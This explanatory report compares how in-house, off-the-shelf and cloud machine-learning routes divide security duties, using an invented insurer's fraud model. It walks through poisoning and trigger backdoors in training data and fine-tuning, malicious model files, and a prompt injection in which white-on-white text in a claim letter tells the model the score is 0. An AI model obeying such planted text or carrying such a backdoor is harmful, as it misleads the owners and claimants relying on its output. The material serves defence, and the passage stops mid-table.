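# Building, Buying or Calling Machine Learning: How the Choice Changes What Must Be Defended

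## What are the three ways to obtain machine learning?

Machine learning is a way of making software in which a program derives its behaviour from examples rather than from rules written by a programmer. The *Guidelines for secure AI system development*, which the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published in 2023 with agencies from more than a dozen other countries, apply the term to any application that finds patterns in data without explicit programming and uses statistical reasoning to produce predictions, recommendations or decisions. This definition covers both a bank's card-fraud score and a chatbot.

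An organisation that wants machine learning can build and run its own model, buy a finished product that contains one, or send its data over the network to a model that another company runs. Organisations usually choose on cost and skill, but the choice also determines who holds the data, who could steal the model or tamper with it, and who would notice if they did.

### Training, weights, inference and APIs

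A model starts as a formula with many adjustable numbers. During training, a program repeatedly runs the formula on examples, compares each output with the right answer, and adjusts the numbers to reduce the error. The final numbers are the weights. A small fraud classifier may have a few hundred of them and a large language model hundreds of billions, but in both cases the weights are a file, and anyone who has the file can run the model. Fine-tuning is a shorter round of training that starts from finished weights and adapts them to a narrower job.

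Inference means running the trained model on an input to get an output. It happens each time a claim, an email or a question comes in, whereas training happens once or every few months. Inference normally doesn't change the model's weights.

An API, or application programming interface, is a fixed format for one program to send requests to another and receive answers. When a company offers a model through an API, the customer's software sends the input over the internet with a secret key that identifies the account. The output comes back the same way, and the model's weights stay on the company's machines.

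### The three routes

The *system owner* is the organisation whose system uses the model and which bears the harm if the model fails, regardless of who built the model. An *in-house model* is one that the owner trains or adapts and then runs itself, on its own or rented machines. The owner gathers the data, holds the weights and decides when to retrain. Even so, it nearly always gets the software libraries from outside, and often the starting weights too.

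A *commercial off-the-shelf (COTS) ML product* is a finished product that a vendor sells in the same form to many customers. Some products run on the buyer's own computers, and others are hosted software that staff open in a browser. The buyer gets a function, such as fraud alerts or virus detection, but often cannot see the model that performs it. The vendor trained that model on data the buyer has never seen and decides when to replace it.

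With a *cloud ML service*, a provider runs the model and the owner reaches it through an API, usually paying by use. The provider may have trained the model or may only host it. Many customers, called tenants, share the provider's hardware, and one machine may process requests from several of them in the same batch. Hosted COTS software also runs on somebody else's computers, but its vendor supplies the whole application, including the user interface. A cloud ML service supplies little besides inference, so the owner's developers write the application and decide what to send to the model and what to do with the answer.

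The NCSC also gives developers three options, but they differ from the three used here. Developers can train a new model, use an existing one with or without fine-tuning, or access one through an external API. This report counts the first two as in-house. The NCSC's list omits finished products, which are what most firms buy.

### Mixed forms

Many systems fall between the three routes. For security, which route a system resembles generally depends on who holds the weights and where the data goes at inference time.

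An organisation has an in-house model even if it downloads an open-weight model, meaning one whose developer has published the weights for anyone to run, and installs it on rented machines. The hosting provider supplies the computers, as it would for a payroll system, while the organisation chooses the weights and configures and secures the server. However, people outside the organisation trained those weights, and an attacker can download the same file. The NCSC advises treating imported weights as untrusted third-party code, because loading them can let an attacker run commands on the machine.

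For security, fine-tuning a model on a provider's platform is closer to calling a model than to building one, even though it involves training. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (Zhao, Li et al., 2025) describes cloud platforms that offer one kind of API for training a custom model and another for getting its predictions, while keeping its parameters hidden. The customer pays for weights it cannot inspect or export, and its training data goes to the provider. The customer therefore has the same security concerns as with any cloud ML service, and is also responsible for any bad examples in the training data it supplied.

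An assistant built into office software is a COTS product, usually a hosted one. The owner may have little say over which model it uses or when the vendor replaces that model. The assistant has wider access than most products because it works on the mail and files that the company already keeps in the same software.

Some products have no model of their own. A vendor may sell a document-checking tool that sends each document to a language model run by a third company. The buyer has bought a product but, in security terms, is using a cloud ML service through an intermediary. The data leaves the buyer's organisation, and the buyer's contract is with a firm that does not run the model. The NCSC observes that such supply chains make it harder for users to understand where responsibility for security lies.

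A reseller's API is also a cloud ML service, but its customer has less assurance about which model is answering. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *From Models to Services*, which maps the security research on hosted language models, point out that the customer cannot verify this unless somebody adds a way to check. They also describe private deployments, common in finance, health care and government, in which the weights run in an environment "controlled or audited" by the customer. A customer that controls the environment has something close to an in-house model, while one that only audits it is still using a cloud service, though it knows more about that service than most customers do.

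The Australian Cyber Security Centre's supply-chain guidance (2025) extends to cases where an organisation outsources the entire system and contributes only the training data. If the contractor delivers the weights, the organisation has an in-house model that somebody else trained, but if the contractor keeps the weights and hosts the model, the organisation is the only customer of a cloud service.

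### How common each route is

Official surveys do not divide the field quite this way, so their figures need some interpretation. The closest figures for Britain come from *AI Adoption Research* (2026), a telephone survey of 3,500 businesses conducted for the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) between February and May 2025. The survey treated machine learning and language tools as separate technologies, and interviewers asked the firms using each how they had obtained it.

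| How UK firms obtained it (2025) | Machine learning | Language tools |
|---|---|---|
| Developed in-house, or adapted existing software | 24% | 14% |
| Bought external or ready-to-use software | 55% | 71% |
| Outsourced the development | 14% | 9% |

Only 169 firms answered for machine learning, against 598 for language tools. The category of bought software is also too wide to distinguish a COTS product from a cloud service, because it includes both a program on the firm's own server and a subscription to a hosted chatbot. Still, buying is more than twice as common as building even for machine learning, where building is most common. In follow-up interviews, many firms attributed this to a lack of technical expertise, and some to cost.

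More recent figures show the same general pattern. According to the ONS, the national statistics office, about 35% of UK businesses with ten or more staff reported using some form of AI in June 2026, up from about 12% in late 2023. They most commonly got it by using free software or buying external software. *AI Adoption and Workforce Change in SMEs* (Bharier, Etheridge and Morais, 2026) surveyed nearly 700 small and medium UK firms and found that around one in ten had a bespoke system.

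Large insurers build much more. *2025 Health Artificial Intelligence (AI)/Machine Learning (ML) Survey Analysis* (Humphreys, 2025) reports that 93 US health insurers, surveyed by the regulators of sixteen states, had developed 55% of their models internally with third-party components, 10% wholly internally and 13% together with a third party, and had taken 15% from a third party outright. Around two thirds of the models are therefore in-house in some sense, but only one in ten has no outside parts. These percentages count models, whereas the British ones count firms, and the survey deliberately included generalised linear models, a classical statistical method that many people would not call AI. Both choices probably raise the in-house share.

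Insurers vary more in how they obtain generative AI, which produces text or images, and they commonly use mixed forms. EIOPA, the EU's insurance regulator, questioned 347 companies in 25 countries for its *Generative AI Market Survey* (2026) and found that nearly two thirds already used generative AI, mostly in trials. DLA Piper's *EIOPA survey on GenAI and insurance* (2026), a law firm's summary, reports that insurers tend to buy standard products for general office needs. For core processes, they write their own applications on top of third-party or open-source models, and 21% of respondents said they fine-tune models.

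### An invented insurer

A hypothetical insurer that wants to screen claims for fraud before paying them can illustrate the three routes. It pays claims with low fraud scores without human review and sends those with high scores to an investigator. In Humphreys's survey, 38 health insurers listed detecting and referring suspect claims among their uses of machine learning for individual policies, and 29 listed automatic decisions on claims that look honest.

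In version A, the insurer trains a classifier on its own past claims, each labelled fraudulent or genuine. The classifier takes fields such as the amount, the date, the type of damage and the claimant's history, and produces a score. The insurer runs it on its own servers.

In version B, the insurer buys and installs a fraud-detection product. The vendor trained the model on other companies' claims and sells the same product to the insurer's competitors.

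In version C, the insurer uses a cloud language model instead of a dedicated fraud model. The insurer's software sends the model each claim letter, with an instruction to list anything suspicious and give a score from 0 to 100. The insurer pays the provider for each letter.

In all three versions the insurer is the system owner. It bears the loss if fraudsters get paid and receives the complaint if an honest claimant waits months for money.

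### Assets, attack surfaces and trust boundaries

An *asset* is something whose theft, alteration or loss would harm its owner. The insurer's past claims and its ability to process new ones are assets in every version. The weights are the insurer's asset in version A, the vendor's in B and the provider's in C. Version C adds two assets that are easy to overlook, the text of the instruction and the API key. A fraudster could learn from the instruction what the insurer looks for, and anyone with the key could run up charges on the insurer's account.

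The *attack surface* is the set of points where an attacker can supply input to a system, read from it or change it. It includes the claim form in all three versions. Version B adds the vendor's update channel, and version C adds the network connection to the provider.

A *trust boundary* is a point where data or control passes between parties that do not fully trust each other. Zhou and colleagues count five in a hosted language model, and version C has all of them. One separates the API from whoever sends it requests, and another separates the insurer's requests from those of other tenants on the same hardware. A third separates the insurer from the provider, and the insurer has to trust the provider's statements about which model ran and how much text it processed. A fourth separates the provider from its suppliers of data, software and weights.

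The fifth boundary is inside the prompt, the text that goes into the model, and separates the insurer's instruction from the claimant's letter. The two deserve very different degrees of trust, yet the model receives both as one sequence of tokens, the word fragments that language models process. Zhou and colleagues note that nothing in current models enforces this boundary. The route and the contract determine who has to guard each of the other boundaries.

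### What attackers do

*Evasion* means altering an input so that a trained model misclassifies it. If fraudsters learn that the classifier in version A tends to flag large round sums, they claim £1,940 instead of £2,000.

In *poisoning*, the attacker alters the training data so that the resulting model misbehaves. Suppose a gang bribes a claims handler to mark its invented whiplash injuries as genuine for a year. The next classifier trained on those records will tend to pass such claims. A *backdoor* is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger. If the handler's false labels all fall on claims that name one particular garage, the classifier may learn to approve any claim that names it and score every other claim correctly. A test on ordinary claims would not reveal the problem. An attacker who can edit the model's weights directly can also plant a backdoor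 without poisoning the data.

*Model extraction* means reconstructing a model, or making a working copy of it, from its answers to queries. Suppose the insurer gives brokers a web page that scores a claim before they submit it. Somebody with a broker's login could send in thousands of made-up claims and train a substitute model on the scores it returns. As Zhao and colleagues describe the method, the attacker uses each round of answers to choose more informative questions for the next, so fewer queries are needed. The attacker can then use the copy to practise evasion, or sell it.

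Someone with the same login could also attempt *membership inference*, which means working out from a model's outputs whether a given record was in its training data. Models often give more confident answers on records they were trained on. A person who knows the details of a neighbour's accident could enter them and judge from the score whether the neighbour had claimed for it.

*Prompt injection* means placing instructions in text that a language model processes, so that the model follows them instead of its operator's. In version C, a claimant writes in the letter, in white type on a white background, that investigators have already cleared the claim and the correct score is 0. The classifier in version A has no comparable weakness, because it takes in numbers and categories and cannot follow instructions.

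*LLMjacking* targets the account rather than the model. The attacker uses stolen credentials to access a language model, or resells that access, at the victim's expense. For example, one of the insurer's developers might paste the API key into a public code repository. If a thief found it the same night, the insurer would be billed for chatbots run by strangers.

Even without an outside attacker, a cloud provider can also harm a customer by serving a cheaper model than it advertised or overstating usage. *Service integrity* means that the model served and the usage billed match what the customer contracted for. Zhou and colleagues found no counterpart to it in researchers' earlier threat lists that covered only the model.

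### Seeing the weights or only the answers

Several of these attacks are much easier if the attacker has the model's weights. Researchers call an attack white-box when the attacker knows the inside of the model and black-box when the attacker can only send inputs and see outputs. A fraudster who has the weights can calculate which small change to a claim lowers its score the most, and can test a million variants on a private computer. Otherwise, the fraudster has to query somebody else's system, where queries cost money, leave logs and run into limits.

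Answers also differ in how much they reveal. A numerical score reveals much more than a bare verdict. Some language-model APIs also return log-probabilities, which show how likely the model rated each candidate for the next token. Certain attackers in Zhou and colleagues' scheme see even less than a verdict. Someone who plants text in a document may never see the reply, and someone who watches the timing of a shared machine or the size of encrypted packets sees no content. The provider, by contrast, sees every prompt and every output.

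A fraudster's access to the insurer's model differs in each version. In version A, the weights sit on the insurer's own servers. An outsider without a broker's login must file a claim in somebody's name for each experiment, and learns only whether it was paid, some weeks later. In version B, a fraudster with a registered company can buy the same product and test claims on it in private, even if the vendor has hidden the weights inside it. In version C, the weights stay with the provider unless it hosts an open-weight model, in which case the fraudster can download the model too and lacks only the insurer's instruction.

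## Who controls each part of the system?

The insurer can patch a server that it runs, but it cannot patch a provider's server or retrain a vendor's model. It can therefore defend only what it controls. Cloud companies divided security duties with their customers before they sold language models, an arrangement they call *shared responsibility*. The versions for AI build on the one for ordinary cloud services.

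### Shared responsibility in ordinary cloud computing

A company that runs its payroll system in its own building must secure all of it, from the door locks to the data. Microsoft's *Describe the shared responsibility model*, a training unit for cloud customers, compares this arrangement with three ways of renting cloud services.

With *infrastructure as a service* (IaaS), the company rents machines. The provider secures the building, the network hardware and the host computers, while the company secures the operating system, the payroll software and the data. With *platform as a service* (PaaS), the provider also maintains the operating system and the software environment that runs the company's own code. With *software as a service* (SaaS), the company subscribes to a finished payroll application. The provider runs nearly everything, and the company decides who can log in, what data to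 enter and how to set the available options.

According to Microsoft, the customer is always responsible for protecting its data, managing its accounts and permissions, securing the laptops and phones that connect to the service, and choosing safe settings. Even if the provider runs its storage flawlessly, the customer can expose every payslip by making one folder public.

Google Cloud publishes a similar division but criticises it because customers have to understand each service they use and every setting it offers, and the services keep changing. Google says that misconfiguration directly causes most cloud breaches, although the threat list it cites, from an industry body, the Cloud Security Alliance (CSA), ranks misconfiguration third. Google also says that the two sides' duties in handling an incident "aren't easily defined". When someone breaks into a rented system, the customer often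 needs the provider's help to investigate.

### How the AI versions divide the duties

AI complicates the division of control because text can act as both data and instruction, and people base decisions on the output. Microsoft splits an AI system into three layers. The platform layer contains the model, the machines that run it and the provider's filters for harmful input and output. The application layer is the software that builds the prompt and connects the model to documents and plug-ins. The usage layer covers what staff type in, what they can access and how the organisation supervises them.

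In general, whoever performs a task has to secure it. Microsoft explains in an e-book that a customer running its own model on rented machines must secure the model, the data and the application. If the customer builds on a model that Microsoft hosts, it must secure the application and its usage. If it uses a finished assistant, it only has to manage how staff use the product and protect the data they put in or get out.

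The *AI Security Scoping Matrix* from AWS, Amazon's cloud business, divides AI systems by ownership into five scopes: a public chatbot, a business application with AI features, the customer's own application on another company's model, a fine-tuned model, and a model trained from scratch. AWS's *Securing generative AI*, a 2024 guide to the scopes, gives the public chatbot and the business application the same diagram, in which the customer controls its own data and the provider controls everything else. The only difference is that the business application comes with a contract between the customer and the provider. A contract can therefore add to the provider's duties without giving the customer more control.

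Google and the CSA assign duties to roles. Google's *Risks* assigns each AI risk to the "model creator", who trains or develops a model, to the "model consumer", who builds an application on one, or to both. *Introducing the CSA AI Controls Matrix* (Catteddu, 2025) describes a catalogue that divides ownership of security controls among four kinds of supplier: cloud providers, model providers, application providers, and "orchestrated service providers", which roughly means companies that connect models to applications. *AI Controls Matrix v1.1* (Bregkou, 2026) reports 247 controls in the current edition, with separate guidance for each supplier role and for the AI customer.

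The CSA's roles suit a chain of several companies, such as a vendor that passes its buyers' documents to another company's model, whereas Microsoft's chart covers only the customer and Microsoft. One firm can have more than one CSA role. In version C the insurer writes its own application, so it is both an application provider and an AI customer. If it followed only the customer guidance, it would overlook much of the work it is responsible for.

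All these schemes agree about machines and staff accounts, but they are vaguer about the model's behaviour, most clearly in the case of prompt injection. In its general page on shared responsibility, Microsoft makes customers responsible for mitigating prompt injection. Yet for finished products such as Copilot, its office assistant, Microsoft says it takes operational responsibility for the full application stack, including plug-ins and safety systems. A Copilot customer can do little to put its own filter between an incoming email and the model. It can limit which mail and files the assistant reaches, and Microsoft presumably means something like that. If so, the customer must contain an attack that mainly Microsoft can block.

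Google Cloud's list of customer responsibilities for its AI platform includes keeping software images up to date, managing access, securing and monitoring applications, and complying with the law. The list does not mention prompt injection, bad training data or a model that misbehaves. AWS gives more practical advice, telling developers to assume that an injection will succeed, that the user can see the whole prompt and that the model may output anything, and to limit the damage in the rest of the application.

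AWS says the customer controls a model fine-tuned on a provider's platform, whereas Microsoft describes tuning as a shared responsibility. AWS probably means that the customer controls who may use the model, since customers often cannot see the weights.

### Five layers and who runs them

Microsoft puts nearly everything a provider does in a single platform layer. Zhou and colleagues divide a hosted language model more finely, into five layers, and a claim letter in version C shows how the layers fit together.

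During *context assembly*, the insurer's software builds the prompt from its instruction, the letter and any policy records it looks up. The prompt goes to the provider's *interface*, a gateway that checks the API key, enforces rate limits and content rules, and counts tokens for the bill. Next, the *inference runtime* schedules the request, processes it in a batch with other tenants' requests, and caches intermediate results to avoid repeating work. The runtime uses weights from *model supply*, the layer that covers training data, base models, fine-tuning and the outside components that go into them. The score then returns to the insurer, and whatever staff or software do with it belongs to the *output* layer.

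Zhou and colleagues drew this stack for language models, but it also fits a fraud classifier if "context assembly" means the code that turns a claim into numbers.

| Layer | A: own classifier | B: installed product | C: cloud language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model supply | Insurer, using outside libraries | Vendor | Provider and its suppliers |
| Inference runtime | Insurer | Vendor's software on the insurer's machines | Provider |
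| Interface | Insurer | Vendor designs it, insurer decides who may use it | Provider; the insurer holds a key |
| Context assembly | Insurer | Vendor, apart from the settings it offers | Insurer |
| Output | Insurer | Insurer, within the product's options | Insurer |

The three routes cannot be ranked from most control to least. In version B the insurer keeps the machines but gives up the code that prepares each claim for the model, while in version C it writes that code but gives up the machines. If the product in version B were hosted software, the insurer would give up both. A reseller would add another company between the insurer's application and the provider's interface. Zhou and colleagues also describe decentralised deployments, in which different companies' machines run different layers, or different pieces of the same model.

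The five trust boundaries fall within these layers. The supplier boundary is at model supply, the tenant boundary is inside the inference runtime, and the boundaries with callers and with the provider are both at the interface. The prompt boundary is in context assembly. Zhou and colleagues rank three kinds of text there by how far the model should obey them: the developer's instruction first, then the user's input, then third-party material. For the insurer, these would be its standing instruction, a claims handler's question and the claimant's letter.

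In version C, the insurer controls the layer that contains the prompt boundary but cannot enforce that boundary. It can choose what text to include in the prompt and limit what happens afterwards.

### Control, duty, evidence and harm

Different parties may control a component, have a duty to secure it, be able to see whether it is secure, and lose if it fails, although discussions of responsibility often merge these roles. For example, the provider controls the cache in its inference runtime and has a duty to keep tenants' data separate there. The insurer can see only how quickly answers arrive. If another tenant uses the cache to work out the contents of a claim letter, the claimant loses privacy and complains to the insurer.

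Evidence is often the hardest of the four for a customer to get. AWS advises buyers of finished applications to review the vendor's design documents and request reports from independent auditors. An auditor can report on whether the vendor's controls work in general, but the insurer will not learn from the report what happened to one letter in March. Some records exist only if the customer asks for them. Curry and Beanish (2025), in *Implementing Secure AI Framework Controls in Google Cloud*, note that Vertex AI, Google's platform for building and running models, does not log prompts or responses by default, except to monitor abuse. This default protects claimants' privacy, but an insurer that has neither kept its own log nor turned on the platform's may be unable to reconstruct how a letter fooled the model.

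A customer's lack of control also limits which defences it can install. Zhou and colleagues assessed 50 published defences for hosted language models and found that customers could deploy 20 of them on their own. The other 30, including every defence based on cryptography or special hardware, need the provider's participation. The researchers coded the defences independently and agreed less about deployability than about most other questions, so the exact split is uncertain. The hardware result is easier to accept because a customer cannot turn on a protective feature in a machine someone else runs.

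Outsourcing gives the supplier control and usually much of the duty too, but the supplier rarely bears the harm. Zhou and colleagues give a hypothetical case in which a developer's application retrieves web pages and calls a model through a reseller. One page contains an attacker's instructions, which enter the prompt and cause the application to send the prompt's contents to the attacker. Another tenant recovers the application's own instruction from differences in response time. The reseller substitutes a cheaper model and overstates the number of tokens. The developer ran the application, the provider ran the shared cache and the reseller relayed the traffic, but the developer and its users bear all the losses. Nobody has reported this whole chain as an incident, though researchers have used injected instructions to send data to an attacker.

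Weights are the main exception. If thieves copy the provider's weights, the provider loses the value of its investment, but the insurer may lose nothing unless a fraudster uses the copy to test claims before filing them.

Contracts and insurance can also shift some of the financial loss to another party. AWS tells buyers to ask whether a vendor will defend them if someone claims the AI's output infringes intellectual property. Google Cloud works with the insurers Munich Re and Allianz to offer its customers cyber insurance. But neither arrangement helps an honest claimant whose payment is late because a model wrongly flagged the claim.

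Outsourcing can still make some kinds of harm less common. Microsoft argues that overstretched in-house teams delay patches and keep hardware past its support date, whereas a large provider can afford better monitoring. It therefore recommends starting with finished products, moving to a hosted model if those fall short, and leaving custom models to organisations with deep expertise in data science and security. Microsoft sells both finished products and hosted models, and it gives no figures for the reduction in risk. Its argument is plausible for servers but much weaker for fraud decisions, because patching a server does not improve a model's ability to detect fraud.

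### The insurer's assets, version by version

*Multi-Agent Framework for Threat Mitigation and Resilience in AI–Based Systems* (Foundjem, Tidjon and colleagues, 2025) lists the assets of a machine-learning system at five levels, from datasets, models and passwords to servers and firewalls. The insurer also has to protect its decision on each score and its ability to keep processing claims, which the list omits because it covers only resources that an organisation owns. Each cell in the table shows who can defend the asset, followed by an exposure that comes with that version.

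| Asset | A: own classifier | B: installed product | C: cloud language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Insurer. A bribed claims handler can mislabel records. | Vendor. False records from another insurer can distort the model. | Provider. Attackers may have planted text in its sources. |
| Weights | Insurer. An intruder or employee can copy or alter the file. | Vendor, with the insurer guarding its installed copy. Fraudsters can buy and probe another copy. | Provider. It can replace the model without the insurer's consent. |
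| Claim data in use | Insurer. Its own staff and logs are the main leaks. | Insurer. The product may send data back to the vendor. | Insurer before sending, provider afterwards. Copies may remain with the provider. |
| Credentials | Insurer. A broker's login allows mass test queries. | Insurer, and vendor for any support accounts. Those accounts offer another way in. | Insurer for its API key. A thief can run up charges. |
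| Serving machines | Insurer. It has to patch specialised ML libraries. | Insurer for the machine, vendor for the product. Updates bring in outside code. | Provider. Other tenants share the hardware. |
| Decision on the output | Insurer. Fraudsters can learn the threshold from which claims it pays. | Insurer, within the vendor's settings. A trick that works on another buyer may work here. | Insurer. A letter can contain instructions that lower its own score. |
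| Availability | Insurer. It needs spare machines and people to repair them. | Insurer, and vendor for faulty updates. One bad update can stop scoring. | Provider, with the insurer preparing a fallback. Outages and usage limits can stop scoring. |

With **training data**, the party that has control also has the evidence of tampering. In version A, the insurer can restrict who labels old claims and compare one handler's labels with another's. Curry and Beanish recommend automated checks that raise an alert when the distribution of values shifts or many fields are empty. These would catch crude tampering but probably miss a handler who mislabels only the claims from one garage, because the totals would hardly change. If the insurer discovers the bribery, it can delete the false records and retrain the model.

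In version B, the records belong to the vendor's other sources, and the insurer cannot inspect them. The insurer can test the product on its own past claims, for which it already knows the answers. This will reveal general weakness, but probably not a backdoor. To get a bad record removed, the insurer has to persuade the vendor to retrain.

In version C, the insurer's bribed handler can no longer poison the model, because the insurer supplies no training data. The insurer would lose this protection if it fine-tuned the model on its own claims. It also cannot see the provider's data. Curry and Beanish say that Google filters harmful and sensitive material out of the data for its foundation models (large, general-purpose models), but the insurer cannot check how well the filtering works.

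In version C, the insurer controls **claim data in use** only until it sends the data. Letters contain names, injuries and bank details, and the insurer decides what to include. AWS points out that a model cannot reveal information it never received. In its example, a customer-service chatbot retrieves a customer's record, which includes an internal fraud score. Removing the score before building the prompt is safer than instructing the model to keep it secret. The insurer can likewise remove account numbers and replace names with codes, but it cannot remove the description of the accident, because the model needs it to judge the claim.

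Once the letter leaves the insurer's systems, protecting it is up to the provider, and the insurer relies on the provider's commitments. Curry and Beanish report that Google promises not to train on customers' prompts without permission and not to store prompts longer than reasonably necessary to generate the output. In version A nothing leaves the insurer's systems, so the insurer needs no such promise, but it must secure the database and the logs itself. Version B is similar if the product works offline. If the product sends data back to the vendor, the insurer has to find out what that data contains.

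The insurer controls the **decision on the output** in every version. A low score leads to payment only because the insurer has written a rule that pays low-scoring claims. The insurer can cap the amount that software may pay without review, or send a random sample of low-scoring claims to an investigator. Both measures work whoever built the model, and both limit the damage from a successful prompt injection. If a hidden sentence in a letter lowers the score to 0, a £40,000 claim still goes to a person when the cap is £1,000.

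The product in version B may narrow these choices, for example by showing only "clear" or "suspicious" and hiding the score. The insurer can still decide what to do with a claim marked "clear".

### What the owner keeps in every version

In all three versions, the insurer controls its data, its identities and permissions, and how it uses the output. Permissions are easy to neglect when a supplier's model sits between the user and the data. AWS warns that foundation models do not enforce access control on what they learned in training or what they receive in a prompt. If the model receives a confidential record, an instruction to show it only to managers will not reliably protect it.

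The surrounding software therefore has to check who is asking. AWS describes a shop's chatbot that looks up past orders. Customer X asks it to pretend that X is customer Y and list Y's purchases. The chatbot passes X's login identity to the order system with each request, and the order system returns only X's orders, regardless of the model's output. The insurer needs the same arrangement if brokers can ask the model in version C about existing claims. In version B, the vendor may supply the access-control software, but the insurer has to define the roles and assign people to them. In version A, the insurer also has to write or install that software.

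The insurer also has to decide in advance what happens when no score arrives. AWS advises developers to set timeouts and limit repeated requests so that a slow model does not stall the whole application, but the insurer must still choose whether to pay unscored claims. Paying them all would benefit fraudsters during every outage, and holding them all would delay payment to honest claimants. The insurer might pay small claims from long-standing customers and hold the rest until the model is back.

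## What must an organisation defend when it runs its own model?

In version A, the insurer must defend every stage itself. It collects the data, trains the model, downloads software and sometimes a starting model, stores the weights, and answers requests for scores. A weakness at one stage often carries over to later ones. A false record in the training data affects the weights, and a malicious library on the training machine can copy the data or alter the model.

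### Collecting the data

To plant a backdoor through training data, an attacker picks a trigger that ordinary inputs almost never contain, such as the name of one garage or an odd string of characters. The attacker then writes examples that pair the trigger with the desired output, and gets them into the data. Training reduces the model's error on every example, including the planted ones. Since the planted examples have the trigger in common, the model learns to associate it with the attacker's output. Once the model is in service, the attacker submits an input containing the trigger to produce that output.

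A gang may be able to poison the insurer's classifier without bribing a claims handler. Suppose the insurer labels as genuine every claim it paid without dispute. The gang can file small false claims that name its garage and collect the money, and the insurer will add the poisoned examples to its records. After the insurer next retrains the classifier on those records, the gang can file larger claims that name the same garage.

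The classifier learns only from claims, but a model that reads letters or judges photographs of damage usually learns partly from the public web. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) showed how an outsider could tamper with such data. Many large image datasets were only lists of web addresses with captions, and each user had to download the pictures. Some of the addresses were on domains whose owners had stopped paying for them. An attacker could buy one of these domains and put different pictures at the same addresses, and anyone who downloaded the dataset afterwards would train on them.

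The researchers calculated that $60 would have bought control of 0.01% of the images in either of two datasets, each with hundreds of millions of images. They bought some lapsed domains, served no pictures from them, and counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. They also simulated the attack by replacing 1,000 images out of about 400 million. The resulting model mislabelled a chosen picture as they intended 60% of the time.

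Another of their methods used Wikipedia, where volunteers usually undo vandalism within minutes. Dataset builders use snapshots of the whole encyclopedia, which Wikipedia made on a fixed schedule and in a predictable order. An attacker could edit an article just before the snapshot reached it, and the snapshot would keep the false text after volunteers had corrected the live page.

Carlini and colleagues found no evidence that anyone had used the lapsed-domain attack, and their prices date from 2022 and 2023. They proposed defending against it with cryptographic hashes. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file, and it changes if the file changes. If the dataset's list includes a hash for each picture, the user's software can reject a substitute, but it will also reject a picture that somebody has harmlessly resized. Six of the ten datasets in the original study adopted the recommended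 checks. Three other datasets that appeared after the paper's first release had no hashes.

An attacker also needs to know how many poisoned examples are enough. Researchers had usually assumed that an attacker had to poison a fixed percentage of the training data, which would make large models very hard to attack. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. The team came mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute.

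The researchers trained language models of four sizes from scratch, from 600 million to 13 billion weights, on about 20 tokens of text per weight. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each dataset and repeated each combination three times, for a total of 72 models. Each poisoned document contained a piece of ordinary text, then the trigger, then several hundred random tokens. These documents were meant to create a backdoor that made the model produce gibberish whenever the trigger appeared in its input.

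The researchers measured success by perplexity, which is low for predictable text and high for gibberish. They counted an attack as successful if perplexity rose by more than 50 after the trigger. With 250 poisoned documents it rose by more than 200 at every model size, but with 100 the attack failed. The largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, yet the attack required no more poisoned documents. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training tokens. If the attack had required 0.1% of the data, the share in an earlier experiment, an attacker would have had to plant about 155,000 documents of the same length.

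Producing gibberish is a simple behaviour, and the researchers chose it partly because they could measure it without further training. They do not know whether a subtler backdoor, such as one that triggers a harmful action in a particular situation, would need more documents. They also did not test whether the backdoor survives the later training that turns a raw language model into an assistant. The largest model was small by commercial standards, and the results are weak evidence about a fraud classifier with a few hundred weights. The results do show that an owner cannot assume a large dataset will dilute the effect of a few bad examples.

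### Training and fine-tuning

An organisation that wants its own language model usually downloads one and fine-tunes it. It inherits any backdoor in the downloaded weights, including any the supplier planted, and can add another through its own fine-tuning examples.

Souly and colleagues also tested fine-tuning, using Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Meta. They trained it to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed the request. When they varied the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000, the attack's success still depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples. Without the trigger, the model continued to refuse, and it did about as well on standard tests as an unpoisoned model. A company therefore can't make a dishonest contractor's fine-tuning examples safe by adding many good ones. Souly and colleagues note, however, that there has been less research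 on how easily an attacker could infiltrate a contractor workforce.

More training on clean data may weaken a backdoor. In another experiment, the trigger made a model switch from English to German, and the effect slowly faded as the researchers kept training it on clean data. How quickly it faded depended on how they had spread the poisoned examples through the earlier training, but they had too few cases to explain the pattern, so an owner shouldn't rely on further training to remove a backdoor.

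Good records are more dependable. If the insurer records who supplied and labelled each example and keeps earlier versions of the dataset and weights, it can remove everything from a suspect source and retrain from an earlier version. Without these records, it may have to discard the model and all the data.

The training machine also needs protection because it can read the entire dataset and write the weights, and it often holds passwords for databases and cloud accounts. Any program that runs on it, including one hidden in a downloaded file, may get the same access.

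### Downloaded model files

The NCSC's advice to treat imported weights as untrusted code reflects the fact that loading some file formats can run code. The best known is pickle, Python's built-in format for saving objects. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding an object. These instructions can call a function, and the file's author chooses both the function and the values passed to it. This is useful for restoring complicated objects, but it also lets a malicious file make Python run a system command while the model is still loading, before anyone has given the model an input.

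Some models need custom code even when their weights are in a harmless format. A configuration file can describe a standard model, but a new design may include operations that the loading software does not support. The developer then supplies Python files along with the weights. In Transformers, a widely used library for loading models, the user allows these files to run by enabling a setting called `trust_remote_code`. The code has the same access to the computer as any other program the user starts.

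*An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model* (Siddiq, Romel and colleagues, 2026) examined this practice on five model hubs, which are online services where developers share models. The largest, Hugging Face, hosts about 2.1 million models. The researchers scanned for security weaknesses and known malicious patterns in about 45,000 repositories that contained custom code, and they read more than 600 developer discussions. They found that developers often relied on unsafe defaults, that the hubs enforced security unevenly, and that many developers did not understand what they were allowing. Most of the custom code in these repositories may be harmless.

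Siddiq and colleagues describe several ways malicious code could reach a user. An attacker might copy a popular model, add harmful code and present it as an improved version. Someone who hijacked a respected developer's account could change the original model, and users would be more likely to trust the altered version. An attacker could also alter the files in transit or in a copy stored on the user's machine.

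Formats that avoid pickle reduce the danger, but some of them still allow code. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues, 2025) compares the formats that five common machine-learning frameworks recommend. The table lists some of these formats.

| Format | Contents | Remaining risk or drawback |
|---|---|---|
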